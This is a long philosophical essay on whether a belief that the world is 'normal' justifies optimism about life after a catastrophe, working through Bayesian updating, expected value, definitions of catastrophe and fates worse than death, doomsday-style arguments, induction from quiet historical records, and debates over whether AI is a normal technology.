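# Whether a normal world gives grounds for optimism about the future after a catastrophe

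## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

A normal-world prior is a belief, held before looking at the particular case, that the future will resemble the present in the ways that matter. Most people seem to have something like it. They know a world of farms, families, governments and a bearable amount of misery, and they assume the future will contain much the same, even after a nuclear war. Others reply that some possible futures are horrific, and that nobody has shown these to be improbable enough to ignore. The dispute belongs to epistemology, the part of philosophy that asks what people are justified in believing. It also matters in practice, for example to research on catastrophic risk and to people deciding whether to have their bodies frozen in the hope of revival.

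The optimist's argument runs as follows.

1. The world is normal.
2. Normal worlds stay much as they are, even through catastrophes.
3. The present is tolerable.
4. So the future will be tolerable.

The pessimist answers with another.

5. Some possible futures are horrors.
6. Nothing excludes them.
7. Their probability is not negligible.
8. So optimism is unjustified.

Few people state either argument this plainly. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, an essay about the value of a future with advanced AI, comes close to the first. It predicts that the future will "look more like it does now", as a compromise among many parties. But it gives reasons, including that AI will probably improve gradually and that people will find AI fairly easy to trade with. Someone with a pure normal-world prior would expect the same result without any such reasons, and would extend that expectation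 to disasters that nobody has yet described.

The second argument draws heavily on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky's *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) compares two universes. In one, a benevolent God allows ordinary misfortune but intervenes when things get bad enough. In the other, each state follows from the previous one by fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules take no account of innocence and set no limit on suffering, so nothing prevents an atrocity if the rules lead to one. Yudkowsky thinks that we live in the second universe, and that many atheists still reason as if they lived in the first, trusting democracy or technology never to lead to anything really bad. He thinks readers who cannot imagine even one lawful universe where dreadful things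 happen are not "yet ready to argue probabilities".

That thought experiment supports only premises 5 and 6. "Nothing excludes them" can mean that no law forbids the horrors, or that no evidence makes them very unlikely, and only the second reading supports premise 7. The laws of physics also allow every coin in the world to land heads tomorrow, though that is very unlikely.

The two conclusions can also both be true. If the probability of a horror is 2%, the future will very likely be tolerable, but 2% may still be far too high to ignore. Whether the optimist and the pessimist disagree depends on whether "optimism" means that a tolerable future is the most likely one or that the range of possible futures is good overall, even counting the horrors.

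### Probability, evidence and expected value

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree. A person's credence in a claim is a number between 0 and 1, and credences over outcomes that exclude each other and cover every case must sum to 1. A list of outcomes with a probability for each is a distribution. The prior is the probability a claim has before the evidence under discussion comes in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, new evidence changes credences in two steps: possibilities that conflict with the evidence drop to zero, and the remaining ones scale up by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. Bayes' rule puts this in a formula. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

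P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose there are only three long-run outcomes, and that the evidence is the news that civilisation has collapsed. All the numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | Value | Probability before | Chance of a collapse on the way | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +1 | 90% | 10% | 64% |
| Empty | 0 | 8% | 50% | 29% |
| Horror | −10 | 2% | 50% | 7% |

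Good futures have 90 points of probability, 9 of which belong to futures that pass through a collapse and recover. Empty futures that include a collapse contribute 4 points, and horrors that include one contribute 1. Learning that a collapse has happened rules out everything except these 14 points, so dividing each share by 14 gives the last column. A good outcome is still much more likely than either of the others, but it is now only 9 times as probable as a horror, down from 45 times before the news.

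The news of a collapse changes the probabilities only because the fourth column makes a collapse more likely on the way to some outcomes than others. Premise 2 is therefore partly a claim that catastrophes are not much more common on the way to horrors than on the way to ordinary life. A long record of ordinary life does not settle this on its own. The encyclopedia gives the example of a birdwatcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Whether she should now be more confident that the next raven will be black depends on her prior, and the two-step rule does not specify which prior to start with.

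Expected value is the sum of the values of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Before the collapse it is 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × (−10) = 0.70, well above the value of an empty world. After the collapse it is about −0.07, slightly below the value of an empty world. The result depends heavily on how bad the horror is. Even before the collapse, with the same 90% chance of a good future, the expected value would be negative if the horror's value were below −45, and at −100 it would be −1.10.

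Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) defines such numbers through choices between gambles. The best achievable future is more than twice as valuable as a lesser one exactly when a coin flip between the best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the lesser future for certain. By the same method, someone who gives a horror the value −10 is indifferent between an empty world for certain and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of the good future and one in eleven of the horror. Many people would refuse that gamble, and some would refuse it at any odds.

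Their refusal is one reason not to rely on expected value alone. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to the theory that a rational person maximises expected utility: infinite or unbounded values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. All four are likely to arise when the possible outcomes include horrors. Expected value also doesn't show how outcomes are distributed, since a guaranteed future worth 0.70 has the same expected value as the gamble in the table. For this reason, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) rejected the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. Taken literally, the formula equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

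### What counts as a catastrophe

In this dispute, a catastrophe is an event that breaks the continuity of civilisation, such as a collapse, a near-extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The definition covers only the event, not how good or bad its aftermath would be.

Most writers on existential risk include a loss of value in their definition of catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) compared three definitions using a story in which a totalitarian regime permanently takes over the earth and a supervolcano kills everyone thousands of years later. If an existential catastrophe is the end of our descendants, it happens when the volcano erupts, although the regime had already done the worst of the damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition adds the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so the regime counts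 as a catastrophe, but it is unclear whether it would still count if it left a slight chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under their definition, the regime's arrival is one catastrophe, and the later loss of the last hope of escape is another.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes the fraction precise by measuring the loss against immediate, painless extinction. One version of her definition compares how much expected value drops when we learn of the event with how much it drops when we learn of such an extinction, and she suggests a threshold of 90% or 50%. In the table above, learning of extinction would lower expected value by 0.70, while learning of the collapse lowers it by about 0.77. By this measure the collapse is worse news than extinction,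 though a good future remains more likely than not.

Greaves also sees a difficulty with treating news this way. If a dictatorship had secretly made itself permanent, its subjects' expectations would fall sharply when they found out, even though the damage was done at the takeover. She therefore leans towards counting only what an event causes. The evidence an event provides still matters to someone asking what to expect after a catastrophe, whatever the event caused.

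The descriptive definition has an advantage here. If "catastrophe" meant an event that destroys most of the future's value, an optimist about life afterwards would concede much of the argument by using the word.

Death tolls alone are not enough to classify catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable disruption, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction, because biological survival, a civilisation's capacities and people's influence over their own future can fail separately. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes a loose convention under which ten million deaths make a global catastrophe. An influenza pandemic could kill that many people without interrupting civilisation. Conversely, the same post cites Toby Ord's idea of a "desired dystopia", such as a world that commits itself forever to a single fundamentalist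 religion, which might arrive without bloodshed and with most people in favour.

### What counts as a horror

A horror is an outcome worse than an empty world or, for one person, worse than being dead. An outcome can be worse than one of these baselines but better than the other.

In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp supplies the test for the world by imagining an asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on earth and prevent it from ever evolving again. In his terms, optimists think the impact would be bad overall, pessimists think it would be good overall, and agnostics decline to say. He argues only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as its rivals. The pessimist of premises 5 to 8 needs only the much weaker claim that the asteroid would have been better than some futures, whatever one thinks of the future we are likely to get. "Empty" has to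 mean empty of all sentient life, so a planet without humans but full of suffering animals does not qualify.

A future with vast suffering is not necessarily below this baseline. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017) defines an s-risk as the risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The Venn diagrams post gives the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who lets happiness outweigh suffering may judge this universe better than nothing, while someone who gives suffering strong priority may call it a horror, even if they agree on every fact about it.

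The personal baseline is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to be frozen. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, describes a "Trap Situation", in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person cannot end it. He adds that all the major philosophical views of why death is bad allow for fates worse than death.

It is harder to say who decides when a life is worse than death. Health economists score states of health on a scale where 1 is perfect health, 0 is being dead, and scores below 0 are worse than being dead. One widely used British set of scores covers 243 states and puts about a third of them below zero, because members of the public, asked to imagine those states, preferred death to spending much time in them. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, found 115 Swedes aged 65 or over whose questionnaire answers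 placed them in such states. About 45% of them said they were happy or fairly happy. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, also objects to negative scores, because patients usually consider their lives well worth living. A later version of the questionnaire, scored by a different method, puts fewer than 5% of its 3,125 states below zero. This evidence is a reason to distrust outsiders who judge by imagination alone, as everyone today must when judging lives in the far future. It does not show that no fate is worse than death, because the Swedish sample is small and poor health in old age is much less extreme than the fates that worry pessimists.

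A world can easily meet one baseline and not the other. For example, a flourishing world can contain a few people in Trap Situations, and a world where every human is content can still be worse than the empty one because of what happens to its animals. Premises 3 and 4 use "tolerable" without specifying which baseline the optimist means.

### Four questions in one dispute

Kaplan and Garrick wanted a definition of risk that would work in many fields, so they divided risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Critics of a study of nuclear reactor safety had complained that any list of accidents leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability to assign it. They noted that one piece of evidence about this category is always available, namely that nothing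 in it has happened yet. The optimist relies on the same kind of evidence.

A fourth question is whether anyone can answer the other three. In *Out of sight but still in mind*, Derbyshire and Aven (2024) want every probability to come with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. An insurer with a century of records and a stranger with a hunch may both say 2%, but the stranger's low figure would be a poor reason to dismiss a terrible event. *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* (2026) uses the same framework, which distinguishes the consequences an assessor has listed from the full range that could occur. Philosophers call it unawareness when someone has missed some outcomes or grasps them too coarsely to value them.

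Much of the disagreement arises because people answer one of these questions with points that bear on another. For example, someone may reply to "it could happen" with "it never has". The premises can be roughly sorted as follows, with the section that examines each.

| Premise or step | Question it mainly raises | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The world is normal | What the claim means | Five things that calling the world normal can mean |
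| 2. Normal worlds stay much as they are | How probable | What an uneventful past shows about the future; What to expect once a catastrophe has happened |
| 3. The present is tolerable | How good or bad | Whether a future like the present would be a good one |
| 5 and 6. Horrors are possible and nothing excludes them | What is possible | How probable the horrors are |
| 7. Their probability is not negligible | How probable | How probable the horrors are |
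| 8. So optimism is unjustified | Whether anyone can say | What can be believed about outcomes nobody can assess |

"A test case: revival in an unknown future" applies both arguments to the decision to be frozen, and "What the arguments support" weighs the two conclusions against each other.

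## Five things that calling the world normal can mean

The optimist's first premise, that the world is normal, could mean any of five things, and it is hard to dispute until someone says which.

| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Constant laws | The laws of nature stay the same. |
| Steady frequencies | Each kind of event keeps happening about as often as before. |
| Resemblance | Future states of the world are like the present one in kind. |
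| Ordinary time | We do not live at a special point in history. |
| A floor | Things cannot fall below a certain level. |

The laws of nature can stay constant even when everything else in the table fails. The asteroid that hit Mexico 66 million years ago followed the same laws of motion as the asteroids that had missed Earth. But species died out far faster than usual, the world afterward had no large dinosaurs, the last of them had lived at a very special time, and no floor kept their numbers above zero.

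The other claims can also hold without one another. If the risk of human extinction stayed at 15% per century, the frequencies would never change. Yet the philosopher Andreas Mogensen calculates in *Doomsday rings twice* that extinction would be more likely than not within 450 years and more than 99% likely within 3,000. Resemblance can survive a large change in frequencies. A few centuries ago roughly half of all children died before growing up, and now about one in twenty-five does, but family life is still recognisable. And a floor is compatible with a future quite unlike the present, provided the differences are bearable.

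The optimist can conclude that the future will be tolerable only if it will resemble the past or if there is a limit on how bad it can get. A limit that guaranteed human survival would still allow horrors. Humans could still go extinct if the limit only kept the future from being worse than an empty world. The universe Yudkowsky describes has fixed laws but neither limit.

Much of the appeal of premise 1 probably comes from confusing these claims. Almost everyone accepts that the laws of nature are constant. Someone who then adds that life will go on much as it does now is making a different claim, resemblance, which needs separate evidence.

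### What "it all adds up to normality" supports

The popular slogan "It all adds up to normality" makes the slide easier. It comes from Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Quarantine* and became common on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. LessWrong's *Egan's law* describes adding up to normality as a property of explanations that add to our understanding without changing what we already know to be true. The Alignment Forum's *Adding Up to Normality* gives the example that apples did not stop falling when general relativity replaced Newtonian mechanics. People tend to use the slogan when a theory such as quantum mechanics disturbs them. If the theory is true, it was already true last week, when everyday life went on as usual.

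Some doubt that the slogan is clear even as a rule about theories. A separate post, also called *Adding up to normality*, suggests that the strict version may be incoherent. That version requires every true statement in ordinary language, such as that an apple is green, to have a true counterpart in the theory. The older advice to "save the phenomena" is only a rule of thumb, which a good theory follows as far as possible.

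Both versions of the rule cover what people have already observed. The theory of nuclear fission had to account for all the uranium that had lain in the ground without exploding. It did, but it also accounted for the bomb. A physicist who said in 1944 that fission adds up to normality would have been right, but it would have been a bad mistake to infer that future wars would be like past ones. Learning how the world works does not change how it works, so the slogan supports constant laws but none of the other meanings in the table.

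### The best case for resemblance

Anyone who expects the future to be broadly the same kind of world as the present should be able to explain what will keep it that way. The two most developed explanations come from writing about AI. One relies on compromise between many parties, and the other on societies absorbing new technology slowly.

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* argues from compromise. It predicts that many stakeholders, including individual humans, will go on sharing influence, so it puts much more probability on futures of intermediate value than the simple story it argues against. In that story, a very powerful AI arrives and humanity either has or has not solved the problem of making it pursue acceptable goals. If humanity has, the result is close to utopia, and if it hasn't, everyone dies, so the distribution of future value has one peak near 0% and another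 near 100%.

Besides gradual progress and trade with AIs, the essay gives other reasons why extremely bad and extremely good outcomes are both less likely. By the time an AI could permanently disempower humanity, weaker AIs will already have changed the world, probably in ways that make it more resilient. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system can be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at anything else. According to the essay, humanity is also fairly unlikely to pursue the most ambitious schemes for an ideal future, even if controlling AI turns out to be easy.

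An extreme outcome usually requires one party to get everything it wants, or everyone to lose. If many parties hold some power and each resists the outcomes it hates most, the results will tend to cluster in the middle. That is a reason to expect outcomes to resemble one another, and perhaps to expect a rough limit on how bad they can get for the parties doing the bargaining.

But the reasoning depends on power staying spread out. It might stay that way after a collapse that left hundreds of scattered communities, but not after a permanent loss of human control or under a regime that nobody could remove. The argument therefore makes some catastrophes look less likely, but it is little guide to life after the ones that concentrate power. The essay also does not discuss horrific outcomes, those worth less than 0%.

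A more influential answer is that the world is normal because it changes slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will affect the world roughly as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count even electricity and the internet as normal. They distinguish between inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own pace. Because people and organisations change slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades and humans to remain mostly in control.

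Radiology is one example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic in the United States had since started using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and hired 55% more radiologists.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as "the median outcome" and give no probabilities for the alternatives. They say they "do not know" what comes after the world they describe, and compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have foreseen computers.

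The median outcome can be good even when possible horrors bring the expected value below that of an empty world, as happens after the collapse in the previous section's invented table. Someone could therefore accept every prediction Narayanan and Kapoor make and still be a pessimist in the sense of premises 5 to 8.

They have since added further conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building better AI systems. He also expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call institutions an important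 source of stability but think they need serious reform. They have founded a research organisation that will, among other things, look for early warnings of recursive self-improvement. They also want society's resilience to become central to managing AI's risks, and think it is the most neglected part of that work today.

The phrase "unless and until" limits the claim to what happens as long as nothing breaks the continuity between past and future, as a catastrophe would. The case for slow change depends on working firms, regulators, professions and courts, so it can't show what happens once those are gone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need it to, because they aren't asking about that.

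Critics object to the reasoning even for the period before any break. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay from 2026, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labour market to still be recognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and little evidence about the technology they are adopting, and that a transformation can take decades and still be a change in kind. The essay also questions the comparison with electricity, because earlier technologies helped people think and act, whereas AI can do the thinking itself.

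The essay's objection to arguments from continuity in general matters more for the normal-world prior. If the many failed predictions of a sharp break were enough to dismiss the next one, the same reasoning would imply that no change could ever exceed the largest one so far, yet every record-breaking change in history has done so. The essay's example is computer chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat the computer Deep Blue six games to nil. Kasparov won that match only four to two, and lost the rematch a year later.

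This objection is stronger against someone with a pure normal-world prior than against Narayanan and Kapoor, who offer a mechanism as well as a record. It also doesn't show that AI will bring a break, because a critic needs a mechanism for that too. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* supplies one by predicting that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years. Once both sides have mechanisms, they can look for evidence of which one is operating, and the word "normal" adds little to the argument. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* suggests dropping the word, because even a gradual path to machines that can replace people in much of what they do would lead to a very unusual world.

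A person can also reject both utopia and doom without expecting the future to resemble what came before. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), criticize stories of AIs remaking the galaxy for not being weird enough. They expect the possible futures to be "much messier and more varied" than visions of utopia or doom. A wider range of futures could include more bad outcomes as well as more mediocre ones.

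### Whether we live at a special time

Another way to defend normality is to argue from our position in history. Copernicus taught astronomers not to assume that the Earth is at the centre, and the physicist J. Richard Gott argued that we should likewise not assume we live at a special time. Bostrom sets out and criticises Gott's reasoning in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002).

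Suppose something has lasted for a certain time and there is nothing special about the moment at which we observe it. Then the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and has a 95% chance of being between 2.5% and 97.5%. If only 2.5% has passed, the time remaining is 39 times the time so far. If 97.5% has passed, the time remaining is one thirty-ninth of it. So, with 95% confidence,

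past / 39 < future < 39 × past.

Our species is about 200,000 years old, so by Gott's formula it should last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott also applied the formula to the Berlin Wall, which he saw in 1969, when it was about eight years old. The predicted range was another eleven weeks to 312 years, and the wall fell twenty years later.

Under the same assumption, the chance that something will end within a further time t is t / (past + t). For humanity and the next hundred years, this is 100 / 200,100, or about 0.05%. That figure, which an optimist may find encouraging, depends on measuring history in years. Bostrom points out that the population has grown so much that a randomly chosen human is likely to live late in history so far, so the argument should count births instead. About 60 billion people had been born when he wrote. If the population levelled out at 12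 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and the formula would give a 75% chance of extinction within 1,200 years. For the next century alone, the chance would be 15 billion divided by 75 billion, or 20%.

The estimate also depends on the subject chosen. Industrial society is roughly 250 years old, and the formula gives it a 29% chance of ending within a century. The optimist presumably cares about that kind of society at least as much as about the human species.

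Bostrom has two objections to the formula itself. First, it leaves out everything else we know. Someone who has joined a plot to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not estimate its future from its age, and people know a good deal that bears on humanity's survival. Second, it doesn't account for long-lasting things being easier to come across. If we might have looked before a thing began or after it ended, finding it still there is some evidence that it lasts a long time.

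The philosopher John Leslie's version of the argument answers the complaint about other knowledge by starting from a prior. It uses the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people should reason as if they were random members of some class of observers, such as all the humans who will ever live. Mogensen gives an example in which the total number of humans is either 100 billion or 100 trillion. Suppose the evidence about extinction risks makes us 95% confident in the larger total. A random human is a thousand times more likely to have been born at our place in the sequence if the total is the smaller one. The odds in favour of a long future therefore fall from 19:1 to 0.019:1, and the probability of a short future rises from 5% to about 98%.

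Mogensen rejects this argument. He thinks that once someone knows they exist here and now, their birth rank adds no evidence. He also thinks that the effect of knowing they exist here and now is cancelled by an opposite assumption, which favours worlds with more people. But he thinks a related argument about importance still holds. He defines a person's importance as the largest expected difference, good or bad, that any action open to them would make to the total value of human history. Many people believe that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called "the time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself and has not yet secured its future by spreading to other planets. If they are right, we are among the most important people who will ever live.

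Suppose that 10 billion people live through this period and that nobody before or after matters as much. They are 10% of all humans if the total is 100 billion, and 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. The ratio is again a thousand, so finding ourselves among them raises the probability of a short future from 5% to about 98%.

William MacAskill starts from a similar thought in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* but draws a different conclusion. If a vast number of people will ever live, the chance that those alive today are among the most influential starts out tiny, and MacAskill doubts that the evidence is strong enough to overcome this. Mogensen also considers the possibility that we may be nearly powerless, like a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid come down. He leans towards this answer but isn't sure.

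Neither philosopher gives much reason for optimism. We could avoid being special in three ways. Humanity could die out soon. The danger could stay as high as it is now, in which case humanity would die out a little later. Or we could have almost no influence over what happens, which is compatible with any future, including the horrific ones.

*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) also gives good reason to distrust this whole style of argument. It parodies Gott's formula with a teacher who reasons that, since Copernicus removed us from the centre of the universe, we must not be at the centre of history either. About 109 billion people have been born, so the teacher concludes with 95% confidence that the number still to come is not within about 10% of 109 billion. It could be zero or many trillions. The parody is as valid as the original, because both exclude 5% of the possible positions in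 history. Gott's formula excludes those near the beginning and end, while the teacher's excludes those near the middle.

Leslie's version doesn't depend on which positions count as special, but Lacki thinks it has worse consequences. Any particular place in a population is less probable the more places there are, so the reasoning counts against every theory with many distinguishable observers, wherever they are and whatever they are like. Applied consistently, it favours solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world. The penalties can exceed a factor of 10 to the power 40. If astronomers discovered a society spanning the galaxy, someone who reasoned this way would have to conclude that the astronomers had faked the data, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of a hoax would be far more probable than the discovery. Lacki allows that an outside observer who picks a member of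 a population at random can reason this way about the population's lifespan, but people reasoning about their own place in history have not made such a random draw.

Even if these arguments worked, they would concern only how long things last or where we stand in a sequence, since none of the formulas contains a term for how good anything is. Gott's formula gives an eight-year-old tyranny the same prospects as an eight-year-old democracy, and a horror that had already lasted 200,000 years would get the same 5,100 to 7.8 million further years as our species. Applying the formula to tolerable conditions themselves would give a range of dates for their end, but no indication of what would replace them.

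### Whether every view of the future is wild

Holden Karnofsky thinks that our time is special on any reasonable view. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argues that people could develop the technology to settle the galaxy within this century. He admits that this sounds suspicious, since it would put us among the first of a huge number of people. He says this kept him sceptical for years, but he argues that the alternatives are odd too.

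If AI is much harder to build than Karnofsky thinks, expansion into the galaxy might be 500 years away. If progress stalls, today's civilisations crumble, and many others rise and fall after them, it might take 100,000 years. Karnofsky draws each path on a timeline of the galaxy, and the difference between them is smaller than a pixel. The universe is almost 14 billion years old, and 100,000 years is less than a thousandth of one per cent of that. On all of these paths, we live just before an almost empty galaxy fills up.

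That leaves the view that expansion will never happen. Karnofsky gives this more than a 50% chance, counting the possibilities that expansion is infeasible, that nobody will choose it, that humanity will destroy itself, and several others. But he would find it very strange to call this outcome overwhelmingly likely, because that would require great confidence about the limits of technology or about choices people will make far in the future. His argument is stronger against someone who is certain that our time is ordinary than against someone who thinks it probably is.

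It is also an argument about the very long run, while many people who call the world normal mean only that the next few decades will be much like the last few. The differences that matter to them are too small to see on the galactic timeline. Suppose, for illustration, that the great transition is equally likely in any year of the period each path allows.

| Path | Chance of the transition within 30 years |
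|---|---|
| 100 years | 30% |
| 500 years | 6% |
| 100,000 years | 0.03% |

Paths that look identical on Karnofsky's chart differ in length by a factor of a thousand, which matters to someone planning a career or a pension. Karnofsky concedes that the slower paths are less urgent for our generation. So his reply does not refute the modest claim, which is quite plausible on the 500-year path but could fail on the 100-year one. His slowest path doesn't establish the claim either, because it involves the collapse of today's civilisations and he does not say when the collapse would start.

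The modest claim is still of limited use to the optimist, because it covers a few decades without a catastrophe and the dispute is about what comes after one. Someone hoping for revival in several centuries is asking about a time when even the 500-year path may have ended. Karnofsky takes seriously the possibility that whoever controls the expansion could fix the settlements' values for billions of years, and he does not assume that the result would be good.

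## What an uneventful past shows about the future

The optimist's second premise, that normal worlds stay much as they are, usually relies on the historical record. Civilisation has survived plagues, famines and two world wars. No disaster so far has left a world that most people would call worse than an empty one.

### What makes an induction a good one

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that neither logic alone nor experience can justify reasoning from the past to the future. Logic can't, because we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow will be different. Arguing from experience that such reasoning will work again because it has worked before assumes what is in question. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, adds that justifying one rule of induction with another starts a regress, because the second rule needs a third.

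Hume's problem of induction is too general to help the pessimist. It casts as much doubt on the belief that bread will nourish us tomorrow as on the belief that civilisation will survive, and the pessimist's warnings also rely on induction. Everyone in this dispute thinks some inductions are better than others, so the question is what makes them better.

Bertrand Russell gave the standard example of a bad inference from an uneventful past in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, then wrings its neck. A man who keeps chickens as pets feeds them every day, but so does a man who raises them for meat. By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other, and daily feeding is certain under both. A chicken that began by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50% should still have done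 so on its last morning, however many times it had been fed.

Norton compares two inferences with the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. Chemists accept the first after measuring a few samples, but the second is very unreliable. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. The strength of each inference depends on facts about its subject, which Norton sums up as "All induction is local." A general principle that nature is uniform can't replace these facts, because the world is uniform in only a few respects and we need the particular facts to know which ones.

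Not everyone accepts this as a complete theory. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the main disputes about induction depend on judgements about its proper standards and aims, which facts alone don't settle. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, addresses a challenge from Richard Dawid, who describes inductions that seem reasonable although no local fact supports them. Norton leaves open where the chain of facts supporting other facts ends. But only a modest part of his theory matters here, which is that a doubtful induction becomes easier to judge once someone names the fact it depends on, because people can then check that fact.

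The absence of horrors so far is good evidence that none will come later if whatever has prevented them continues to do so. Several things may have prevented them. Every tyrant has died, and death has ended the suffering of every victim. No ruler has controlled the whole world, so there have always been rivals, and usually somewhere to flee to. Most people dislike cruelty and resist it when they can. For most of history, nobody had the means to watch or control everyone at once.

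Each of these explanations supports the induction only for as long as it holds, and the lack of means gives it the weakest support. If there have been no worldwide horrors because nobody was able to cause one, the record is like that of a teenager who has never crashed a car because she has never driven one, which would not justify offering her cheap insurance.

### Counting quiet years

Someone who knows nothing about causes might still hope that a long enough quiet period counts for something. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much, on certain assumptions. Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance p of happening in each year, independently of other years. Suppose also that, before looking at the record, we treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the probability of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaged over all values of p,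 this comes to

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 1).

By the same reasoning, the probability of n + m quiet years is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the probability that the next m years will be quiet if the first n were, which is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The remaining probability belongs to futures with at least one event:

P(at least one event in the next m years) = m / (n + m + 1).

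For a long record the 1 makes almost no difference, and without it this is Gott's formula.

*Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years, so the rule gives a chance of extinction in the next century of 100 / 300,101, or about 0.03%. If the count starts with farming, about 12,000 years ago, the chance is 0.8%. If it starts with nuclear weapons, which people have had for only 81 years, the chance is 100 / 182, or about 55%. The event and the formula are the same each time, but the highest answer is more than 1,600 times the lowest because the reference class, the set of past cases from which the frequency comes, is different.

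The longest and shortest records are both poor guides. More than 99.9% of the years in the long record passed before nuclear weapons existed, so it is weak evidence about nuclear war. The short record covers the nuclear era but contains so little information that most of the 55% comes from the prior. In 1945, with no years yet observed, the rule would have given a 99% chance of extinction within a century, which few people would have accepted even then.

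Suppose instead that someone in 1945 had been as confident as if they had already seen 1,000 quiet years. They would have put the chance of a catastrophe in the following century at 9.1%, and after 81 quiet years they would now put it at 8.5%. So the nuclear age so far should greatly reassure only people who started with an unreasonably high estimate of the risk.

It makes more sense to match each danger with a record that fits it. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) did this for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, our species would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard rates that high as almost certainly wrong. At 1 in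 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. They also apply the method to the genus *Homo*, about two million years old, and conclude that the yearly rate is probably below 1 in 870,000. The three limits are about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01% per century.

They then checked these limits against other evidence. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well within all but the strictest limit. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the enormous Toba eruption 74,000 years ago.

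This is the kind of induction Norton asks for, because it rests on an explicit fact, that our ancestors faced the same natural dangers as we do, at the same rate or a higher one. The model may be mistaken, but the separate checks make a large error less likely.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits do not cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or man-made climate change, and that even a natural disease can now travel further than it once could. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, predicts that new technology will make still more devastating weapons possible. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. By his estimate, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the highest of the three limits. So the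 long record gives good grounds for not worrying much about asteroids, but it doesn't support general optimism. The limits also apply only to extinction, so horrors that people survive could still happen at any rate.

### How long a peace has to last

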